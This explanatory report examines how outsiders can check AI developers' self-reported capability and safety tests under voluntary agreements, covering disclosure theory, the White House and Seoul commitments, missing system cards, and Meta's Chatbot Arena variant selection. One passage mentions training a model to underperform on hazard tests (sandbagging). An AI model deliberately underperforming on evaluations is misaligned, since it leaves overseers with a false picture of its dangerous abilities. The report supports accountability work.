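# Verifying AI Developers' Self-Reported Capability and Safety Tests under Voluntary Agreements

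## What developers report, to whom, and what it takes to check a report

The companies that train advanced AI models, called developers, test them for dangerous abilities and publish the results. Many have promised to do so in agreements that no court or regulator enforces. Each developer chooses its own tests, runs them, scores them and writes up the results, so customers, governments and rival developers must decide how far to believe its self-reports.

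The tests come in two kinds. A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, such as whether it can break into a computer network or find the mistakes in a laboratory protocol. A safety test measures how the model and the protections around it behave, including whether the model refuses a request for help with a weapon, whether a filter catches the answer if it doesn't refuse, and how much effort an attacker needs to get past both. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, capability tests usually come first. The developer checks whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon. Only a model that has crossed it needs extra safeguards and tests of those safeguards. A wrongly low score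 at the first stage can therefore end the inquiry and leave a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

Developers publish their test results in a system card, also called a model card, which accompanies a model and describes its abilities, risks and tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the part of the card that covers chemical and biological dangers, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI developers. A full entry would state which threat the test addresses, how many questions it had and how the developer marked them. It would also include the model version, the prompts and tools used, the scores with a margin of error, a comparison with human performance, and the developer's conclusions. Actual cards often omit basic parts of this information, and McCaslin and colleagues found little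 consistency between them.

A voluntary agreement creates no legal duty to run a test or publish its result, gives no regulator the job of checking, and sets no penalty for doing neither. Other laws may still apply, such as those against deceiving customers and investors. Developers have disagreed about whether voluntary commitments are enough. In comments that informed *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on testing.

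There are four main agreements. Leading developers made commitments to the White House in 2023, and a larger group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice followed in 2025. Signing the code is optional, but the AI Act behind it is binding law. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or single test method.

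### Two audiences, two temptations

Self-reports under such agreements have two audiences. One is the broader public, including customers, investors, insurers and policymakers. The other is the companies that signed the same agreement, which read the reports as competitors. Each signatory bears the cost of testing and restraint and wants to know that the others do too. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier AI Auditing*, when nobody can tell who is bearing that cost, careful developers pay more for safety while less careful ones make similar claims at lower cost.

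A developer benefits from making its model look capable to customers and investors. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* that AI sellers can highlight favourable benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and under-report limitations and safety risks.

Developers benefit from low scores instead when they report to regulators or to partners in an agreement that limits model capabilities. If the signatories had agreed to pause once any model passed a set score on a test of hacking skill, a developer whose model was about to pass would much prefer a low score. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions a crude way to get one, training the model to underperform on the test. Scores can also be kept low without deceit. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow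 the scope of their work, or to sign off early, to meet a launch date.

A developer may be tempted both to overstate a model's useful abilities and to understate its dangerous ones in the same system card, because these abilities overlap. For example, a model that can find flaws in a customer's software can also find them in other people's. Readers therefore can't discount every reported number by the same amount, and have to consider whom the developer wanted to please with each one. Sometimes even the direction of the bias is unclear, since a high danger rating also makes the model look strong.

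### Cheap talk and verifiable reports

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defined cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses an example to show its limits when the speaker has something to gain. A firm must put a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an undemanding one. She knows whether her ability is high or low, but the firm thinks the two are equally likely. The firm gains 1 by putting a high-ability Sally in the demanding job, 3 by putting a low-ability Sally in the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better.

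Sally will therefore claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the firm learns nothing from the claim. It still considers the two possibilities equally likely, so it expects ½ × 1 = 0.5 from the demanding job and ½ × 3 = 1.5 from the undemanding one, and always offers the undemanding one. If Sally is able, she gets a payoff of 0 instead of 2, and the firm gets 0 instead of 1. Similarly, when a developer with a safe model reports to a regulator, both lose out because a developer with a dangerous model could make the same claims.

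But Farrell and Rabin also show that cheap talk works well when a false belief would hurt the speaker, and that it can convey rough information when the two sides' interests partly agree. They add that real people seem to lie less than the theory predicts. Developers' interests probably overlap partly with their readers', because developers want to sell their models but don't want to be blamed for a disaster. An unverified system card is therefore somewhat informative, but how informative depends on motives the reader can't observe. The motive to shade a result is strongest when a model is close to a threshold, which is also when the result matters most.

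A report is verifiable if someone other than its author can establish from evidence whether it is true. Even a detailed report may not meet that test. A developer could supply every item that McCaslin and colleagues ask for and readers would still have to take its word, because their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. They also concede that outsiders may be unable to repeat a result even from a very detailed report, because the developer may have used a private version of the model or private software. Verifiability also matters for honesty, because a false report can damage a developer's reputation or lose it a lawsuit only if someone can show that the report was false.

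### One sentence, five questions

A developer might write in a system card, "Our model solved 0 of 20 dangerous tasks." This result is reassuring only if five conditions hold: the test took place (existence), the stated result is correct (accuracy), the tested model is the one in use (identity), the developer reported all the relevant results (completeness), and the test measures the danger it is supposed to measure (validity). The statement can be literally true even if any of the last three conditions fails.

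A checker needs to confirm that the reported runs took place, because a score can be accurate even if the model never attempted some of the tasks. If the developer ran only eight of the twenty tasks before the launch date and the model failed all eight, it has still solved 0 of 20. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask for the number of items the model faced as well as the number in the full test. Logs of the runs would settle how many tasks the model attempted, provided that someone can show the logs are genuine.

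The number of tasks a model is reported to solve depends on the marking rule. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a model that completes nine steps out of ten in every task scores zero. An answer key can also lower the score by rejecting right answers given in unexpected units. If the developer runs each task ten times and counts it as solved only when most attempts succeed, a model whose only successes are one attempt in ten at each of six tasks scores 0 of 20. With dangerous work, one success may be enough, which is a reason to publish the best run alongside the average. An outsider who has the model, the tasks and the marking rule can also rerun the test. The Frontier Model Forum reports that such replication often reveals errors in the original set-up, or scores that shift with small changes in the wording of the prompt.

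"Our model" is ambiguous too. It may mean an early snapshot, since developers test during training, and early snapshots are often weaker than the product. It may also mean a model with all its safeguards in place, which refused all twenty requests. The zero would then reflect the safeguards, and an attacker who got round them might find a capable model underneath. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards. Safeguards don't always lower the score. In two chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher. Even when the tested and released models match, Brundage and colleagues warn, a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as developers alter the model or the software around it.

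Even if the right model attempted all twenty tasks and failed them all, the test may not be valid, because the tasks may have been the wrong ones. The Frontier Model Forum gives two examples. Scores on biology tests that ask about pathogens may reflect general knowledge of microbiology more than any ability to make a weapon, and some hacking exercises mostly reward puzzle-solving. Tasks can also be so hard that failing them rules out very little.

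Test results also depend on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. They depend too on the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A developer that allowed one attempt, with no tools and a short time limit, has measured what a user would get with little effort. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which single elicitation techniques raised a model's scores to the level of significantly larger models. Even in a flawless test, a model that failed twenty times out of twenty could still have a true success rate noticeably above zero.

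### Why completeness is the hardest to establish

The developer may have had three sets of twenty tasks and reported only the set with the zero. It may also have repeated the test with a better harness, seen the model solve four tasks, and left out that run as unrepresentative. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting tests, includes a question about whether the developer ran the evaluation on earlier versions of the model and omitted the results. An outsider can start on the other four questions by examining the reported test, but that would not reveal omitted results. The logs would show twenty failures, and anyone who repeated the test would get twenty failures again, even if the developer had left out a run with four successes.

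Economic theory offers some hope that sceptical readers are enough to make developers report completely, without anyone forcing them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that if people can prove what they know at no cost, others can infer bad news from their silence. Suppose developers have provable safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If readers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 50, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent developers now average 25, so those above 25 will publish too, and this continues until only the very worst have any reason to stay silent. Economists call this process unraveling.

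The trouble is that silence can be innocent. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a person with no information can't prove it, so a person with bad news can pose as someone who has none. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, restate his model, and putting numbers into it gives a sense of the size of the problem. Let a safety score fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, with higher scores safer, and let q be the probability that the developer never ran the test. A developer that has a score publishes it if it beats what readers would assume from silence; call that cut-off τ. Silence comes either from developers with no score, whose models average ½, or from developers hiding a score below τ, whose models average τ/2. The cut-off settles where the blend of these two groups averages exactly τ, which works out as

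q(½ − τ) = (1 − q)τ²/2.

With q = 0, the cut-off is 0 and everyone publishes, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. With q = 0.1, the cut-off is about 0.24, so a one-in-ten chance that no test took place lets developers hide roughly the worst quarter of their results. With q = 0.5, they can hide the worst 41 percent. Rational readers are right about silent developers on average, but they can't tell which ones are hiding something. For most of the extra tests that a developer might have run and left out of a report of "0 of 20", an outsider can't tell whether the test happened, so q is far from zero.

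Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Some details would help an attacker, and McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave those out of the card, show them to an independent body, and publish that body's statement. Other details are trade secrets. Bertomeu and colleagues treat all such reasons as a cost of disclosure that the speaker knows and the audience has to guess. Because of that uncertainty, a developer that withholds information for a dishonest reason can appear to have an honest one.

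Developers' own promises to publish don't cover every run of every test either. In policies from 2025 that McCaslin and colleagues quote, Anthropic promised to release "key information" about its evaluations, and OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, capability evaluations in each risk category it tracks, and any other context that was decisive for release. Each developer judges what is key or decisive.

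Incomplete reports can still be useful. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people chose among AI systems of mixed quality, and those who saw one of two quality figures avoided the bad systems far better than those who saw neither. But the figure was true and the researchers chose which one to show, so the result may not apply when a seller picks the figure after seeing both.

Checking that a report is complete requires looking for tests the developer didn't mention. Public documents are rarely enough for this, and Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders who rely on them usually can't tell whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. An unreported test leaves traces inside the company in the use of computing power, internal records and the memories of staff. Brundage and colleagues want outside evaluators, people who test a developer's models or check its claims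 without working for it, to have access to all three. They grade audits on four levels, and only at the highest could the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

Having the developer commit to a list of tests in advance also helps outsiders check its report, and takes fewer resources. Before testing begins, the developer gives an outsider the list or publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which fixes the contents without revealing them. Once the developer reveals the list, outsiders can see which planned tests have no published result. They still can't detect tests that the developer ran without listing them.

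## The 2023 White House commitments: scoring promises from public documents

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful AI models for dangers and publish reports on them. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple signed in July 2024.

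The sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covers self-reports. The companies agree to publish a report for every significant new model within the scope of the commitments. Each report should describe the safety tests the company ran, the model's main limitations, its effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing.

The text sets no deadline for these reports. It also covers only models more powerful overall than the industry's current best, so a company could release a strong model without reporting on it if a rival's model was more powerful. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

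### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the sixteen signatories could show they had kept their promises. They split the wording of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each company they gathered blog posts, press releases, research papers, model cards and policies published up to the end of 2024, then used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, so leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count.

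Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They disagreed on 117, almost a quarter, and the whole team settled those scores. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. One commitment, for example, has companies "protecting children" without saying from what or how.

| Commitment | What companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
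|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have insiders and outsiders attack the model to find its dangers | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Model weight security | Protect unreleased models from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| 4. Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Watermarking | Let users recognise AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
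| 6. Public reporting | Publish abilities, limits and test results | 7 | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Study bias, privacy and other harms | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic followed with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. The average was about 53 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

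The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish, though the first group's extra time might explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that signing changed a company's behavior.

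Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results, and either one is the lowest for any commitment. The averages differ because the text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while the score table gives it full marks.

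The best result, on watermarking, is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks by default. Those marks account for four of Anthropic's 24 points. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent.

In the public reporting category, all sixteen companies described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations, and five earned the point for reporting adversarial testing results. Some of the others, such as Palantir, mostly don't build their own models and may have had little to report.

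### A score for what companies write

Wang and colleagues' reasons for individual scores show how much depends on wording. Adobe said it red-teamed its Firefly image generator internally but left unclear which risks it had covered, so it got no point. Amazon earned the point for reporting safety evaluations because it said it had evaluated its models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It got no point for adversarial testing because it described its methods but not its results. Anthropic earned the insider-threat point because one of its policies indicated that it had an insider-threat programme.

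A company will therefore score zero if it says nothing about its tests, however carefully it runs them, and can score one for bad tests that it describes well. The method comes closest to answering the first of the five questions to ask about a self-report, whether the test took place, but even there it relies on the company's word.

Wang and colleagues excluded press reports for fairness, so that companies would control their own scores. But this also excluded most of the evidence against the companies. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Even if accurate, this account couldn't have lowered OpenAI's score.

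The same article quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks developers' safety work, as saying that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, did not cover flaws in the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on that commitment. OpenAI may have changed the bounty before the end of 2024, or Stein-Perlman and Wang's team may have applied different standards.

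Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't prove a company broke its promises. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and publishing too much detail about the security of model weights could help someone steal them. Their main criticism is that the agreement didn't assign anyone to monitor it, so companies judged their own compliance. Meta, for instance, claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information shared beyond what was already public. They suggest that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment.

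### The Seoul promise and Anthropic's revision

In May 2024, nine of the White House signatories and seven other companies, including xAI, agreed to a more demanding text at a summit in Seoul. According to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, each company promised to assess its models before deployment and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to name the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

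The companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, and to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing their models. The text still sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. It says the companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they explain the changes in public.

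Anthropic already had a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy matched each level of dangerous capability with a set of protections, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

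Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its claim that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

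Karnofsky gave another reason for dropping the pledge, which affects how far to trust a self-report. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky didn't think this had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls, but any developer would face the same problem if it tied an expensive pause to the result of its own test. Dropping the pledge relieves some of that pressure but also removes the consequence that made the test matter.

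Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, and sees the revision as the predictable result of letting companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance. The article cites the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Gallagher and Anthropic largely agree on the cause, since both say that a rule binding only one company can't survive competition. Gallagher proposes that outsiders write the standards and check compliance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes a small step towards outside checking, with sections on published risk reports and their external review.

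Whether the revision broke the Seoul agreement is debatable, and no one has the authority to settle the question. Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the agreement's clause on evolving approaches requires. But signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, and a company that won't pause alone may not be able to keep that promise.

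### Late cards and missing cards

Two releases in early 2025 raised doubts about whether companies were keeping the promise to publish. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's system card. In late March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as leading common benchmarks, without a card. A Google spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

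A six-page card followed in mid-April. According to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI's case against the company, the card didn't mention external testing until Google edited it on 28 April, and the edited version still didn't name the testers. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Google as calling any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google said the model was still a "preview" and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version.

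Sixty British lawmakers disagreed and signed an open letter that August accusing Google of a breach of trust. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for reports, so the lawmakers had a stronger case that Google had violated the intent of the promise than that it had violated the wording.

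OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's own reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks, so this defence fits the narrow scope of the July 2023 commitments quite well. However, Kahn and Nolan note that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had found some risks, though not at a level that would block a release. Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had reached that level.

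xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and didn't answer questions about whether one existed. The company had not signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

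xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, more than a month after the release. The company published another for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. But when it released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, under the name SpaceXAI, it again did so without a card, according to the trade publication Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*.

Sometimes a developer points to an older card instead. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, and it scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean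 that Google had pointed to tests of a different model. The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it.

### What silence tells a reader

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said the Gemini model card may have had little detail because Google hadn't finished testing, or because it had finished but now withheld results until a model's full release. A suspicious reader could add a third explanation, that the results were bad, and outsiders had no way to tell which was true.

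Grossman and Milgrom's unraveling argument would rule out the innocent explanations for silence. In it, readers treat silence as bad news, so developers disclose their scores until only the worst stay silent. But the argument holds only if every developer has tested its model and readers know this. Developers must also be able to prove their scores at no cost and gain from looking safe.

Dye's objection removes the first condition. If 100 developers have models that are equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, and 50 of them never ran the test, then in Dye's model the tested developers that score below about 41 stay silent. This cut-off solves x² + 2x − 1 = 0, where x is the score divided by 100. Roughly 21 of the 50 tested developers fall below it, and readers can't distinguish them from the 50 that never tested, so they assume a score of 41 for all 71. That is too high for a developer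 whose model scored 5 and too low for the untested developers, whose models would average 50.

If a duty to test ensured that every developer ran the test, readers would know that a missing result had been withheld, and the unraveling argument would apply again. The duty would have to be close to universal, though, because the cut-off below which developers can hide scores falls slowly as the share that didn't test shrinks. If that share is q, the cut-off is √q/(1 + √q). Even if only one developer in a hundred hadn't tested, the others could hide scores below about 9 out of 100.

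On paper, the White House signatories already had a duty to test, since their first commitment was to red-team their models. But readers can infer something from a developer's silence about results only if they believe it ran the tests, and nobody was checking. Google and Hendrycks both said that tests had taken place. Readers who believed them should have counted the missing results against the developer, because a lack of testing could no longer explain the silence. Google could still say that its report was on the way, so a duty to test also needs a deadline for reporting results.

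An outside body could help a good deal just by confirming that a developer had run a test, without seeing the score. It would have to know which test, or the developer could meet its obligation by running an easy one. Developers that publish their scores would also have to prove them, because otherwise one that scored 20 could report 60. Readers would also have to care about the results. Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen companies described their models' abilities but only five reported safety evaluations, which suggests that customers reward companies much more for disclosing abilities than for disclosing safety evaluations.

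## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: how selective testing inflates a capability score

Customers reward a high capability score, and in 2024 and 2025 few scores drew more attention than those from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. Outsiders collect the votes and compute the scores, so nobody has to trust the developer that the test took place or that the arithmetic is right. But developers choose which models to enter, and Meta's entry in April 2025 shows how much that choice can inflate a score.

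Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt and see answers from two unnamed models side by side, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). They then vote for one of the models, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

Simply counting wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also serves for ranking sports players. It gives each AI model a score R, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

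P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with equal scores should each win half of their battles (the Arena's term for these contests) against each other. A lead of 100 points predicts 64 wins in 100, and a lead of 400 predicts 91. The Arena's software finds the scores that best fit all the votes, so it can also compare two models that never faced each other but shared opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of the site, points out that the method assumes unbiased sampling. That assumption fails if a developer can pick which results count.

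### The model on the leaderboard and the model for download

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, reported an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download.

The Arena's operators responded to complaints by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. In those battles, it gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The operators also entered the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

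Meta said that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. The German technology site heise, in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, noted that the Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But readers couldn't tell from the label that the result didn't apply to the free download. Heise also reported that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions.

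In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena's operators said Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". They said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in a podcast interview quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the Arena, and that the released version had no such tuning.

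In an interview covered in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said more bluntly that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and may have held a grudge, but he and Zuckerberg agree on the main fact that Meta advertised one model with another model's score.

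Of the five questions, this failure concerns identity. The score of 1417 was real, and the word "experimental" was accurate. Outsiders caught the mismatch between the tested model and the released one because the weights were public and the Arena's operators could run the downloaded model themselves. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own servers, outsiders would have needed some technical proof of which model had produced the answers.

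### Twenty-seven private entries

Developers can also test unreleased models on the Arena under code names. Singh and colleagues examined this practice with data on two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the researchers looked for them by running a script on the site from January to March 2025. The script collected 5,864 battles and prompted the models to identify themselves.

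In the run-up to Llama 4, 27 code-named models answered "Meta" when asked who had trained them. Google had ten such models and Amazon seven. A smaller search of the Arena's separate leaderboard for image-reading models found another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which doesn't name Meta, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, and it ranked second.

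These counts depend on how models identify themselves, which is sometimes wrong. Several of the operators' own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. Some of the Meta attributions look solid, though. The model code-named "kronus" gave a Meta answer 73 times. The search also coincided with Meta's launch, so it may exaggerate how unusual Meta was.

Many of the study's researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the Arena and felt that the site showed its models too rarely. They disclose this, and say that while complaining to the operators they learned that some companies were privately testing several variants. The operators deny favouritism. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that the operators had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January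 2025.

### What the best of 27 gains

Reporting only the best of several privately tested variants inflates a score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer enters N equally good variants, and the Arena's measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points. The score of a variant chosen before the votes come in is an unbiased estimate of the true score. The highest of the N scores is too high on average, because it belongs to the variant with the most favorable error.

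A single score has about a 7 percent chance of landing more than 1.5s above the true score. With ten variants, the chance that all stay below that mark is 0.933^10, or about one half. On average, the best of ten scores exceeds the true score by about 1.5s, and the best of 27 by about 2.0s. If s is 10 points, the developer gains about 15 points on average from testing ten variants and 20 from testing 27, without improving the model.

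An error of 10 points is realistic. For evenly matched models, Singh and colleagues put the error s at about 347/√n after n votes, so it is 10 points after roughly 1,200 votes. After 3,000 votes, s falls to 6.3 points and the gain from testing 27 variants falls to about 13 points.

Users would hardly notice a true difference of 20 points, since the better model would win only 53 battles in 100. On a crowded leaderboard, though, 20 points can move a model several places. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The operators objected that the two margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. They were right, but a developer that can publish the 1069 and withhold the 1052 can use that noise to raise its reported score.

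The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated 20 variants that differed in quality and found a gain of about 50 points, although a summary box in their paper still gives a gain of 100 points from just ten variants. The operators simulated identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the study, they argue that the larger figure mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

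Choosing the best of many variants can raise a score mostly by finding a better model. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example that Singh and colleagues use, and the votes add an error with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The top scorer of 27 variants would then score about 42 points above the average variant. Roughly 38 of those points would come from being a better model and 4 from luck.

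But "better" here means better at pleasing Arena voters, and users benefit only if the developer releases the top-scoring version, which Meta didn't do. Meta's switch of models probably affected its ranking much more than luck did. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another Cohere model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models in between. A 20-point gain from luck could therefore hardly explain a drop from second place to 32nd.

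Hiding scores leaves the reported results incomplete, which would matter even if the inflation were small. In their first reply to the study, Chatbot Arena's operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that their reply didn't address companies that test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. He added that the unpublished scores would help outsiders judge how well those companies were building useful models.

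Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a provider can test, perhaps to three at a time. If developers also had to declare all their submissions in advance, readers would know how many variants were tested and could discount the best score accordingly.

The Arena's operators instead label the score of a model tested on the site before release "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive (LMArena, 2025). New votes reduce the effect of luck because they played no part in choosing the winner. Adding 2,000 new votes to the 1,200 behind a 20-point bonus would shrink the bonus to about 7.5 points, and a score based only on the new votes would have no bonus. But developers may still test many variants, see the results in private and withdraw the losers, so readers don't learn how many variants they tested.

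Declaring submissions in advance has limits too. A developer could hire its own raters, compare a hundred variants and enter only the one they liked best. That variant's luck in the private ratings wouldn't raise its Arena score, but its tuning to voters' tastes would. Advance declaration is weaker still for tests that developers run in-house, since a developer can try the test first and write its declaration afterwards. If it wanted a dangerous ability to look small, it would report only the lowest score, and the selection would understate the ability instead of inflating it.

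### One model, two harnesses

A developer with a single model can still choose among results by varying the harness that runs it. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in the other. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves.

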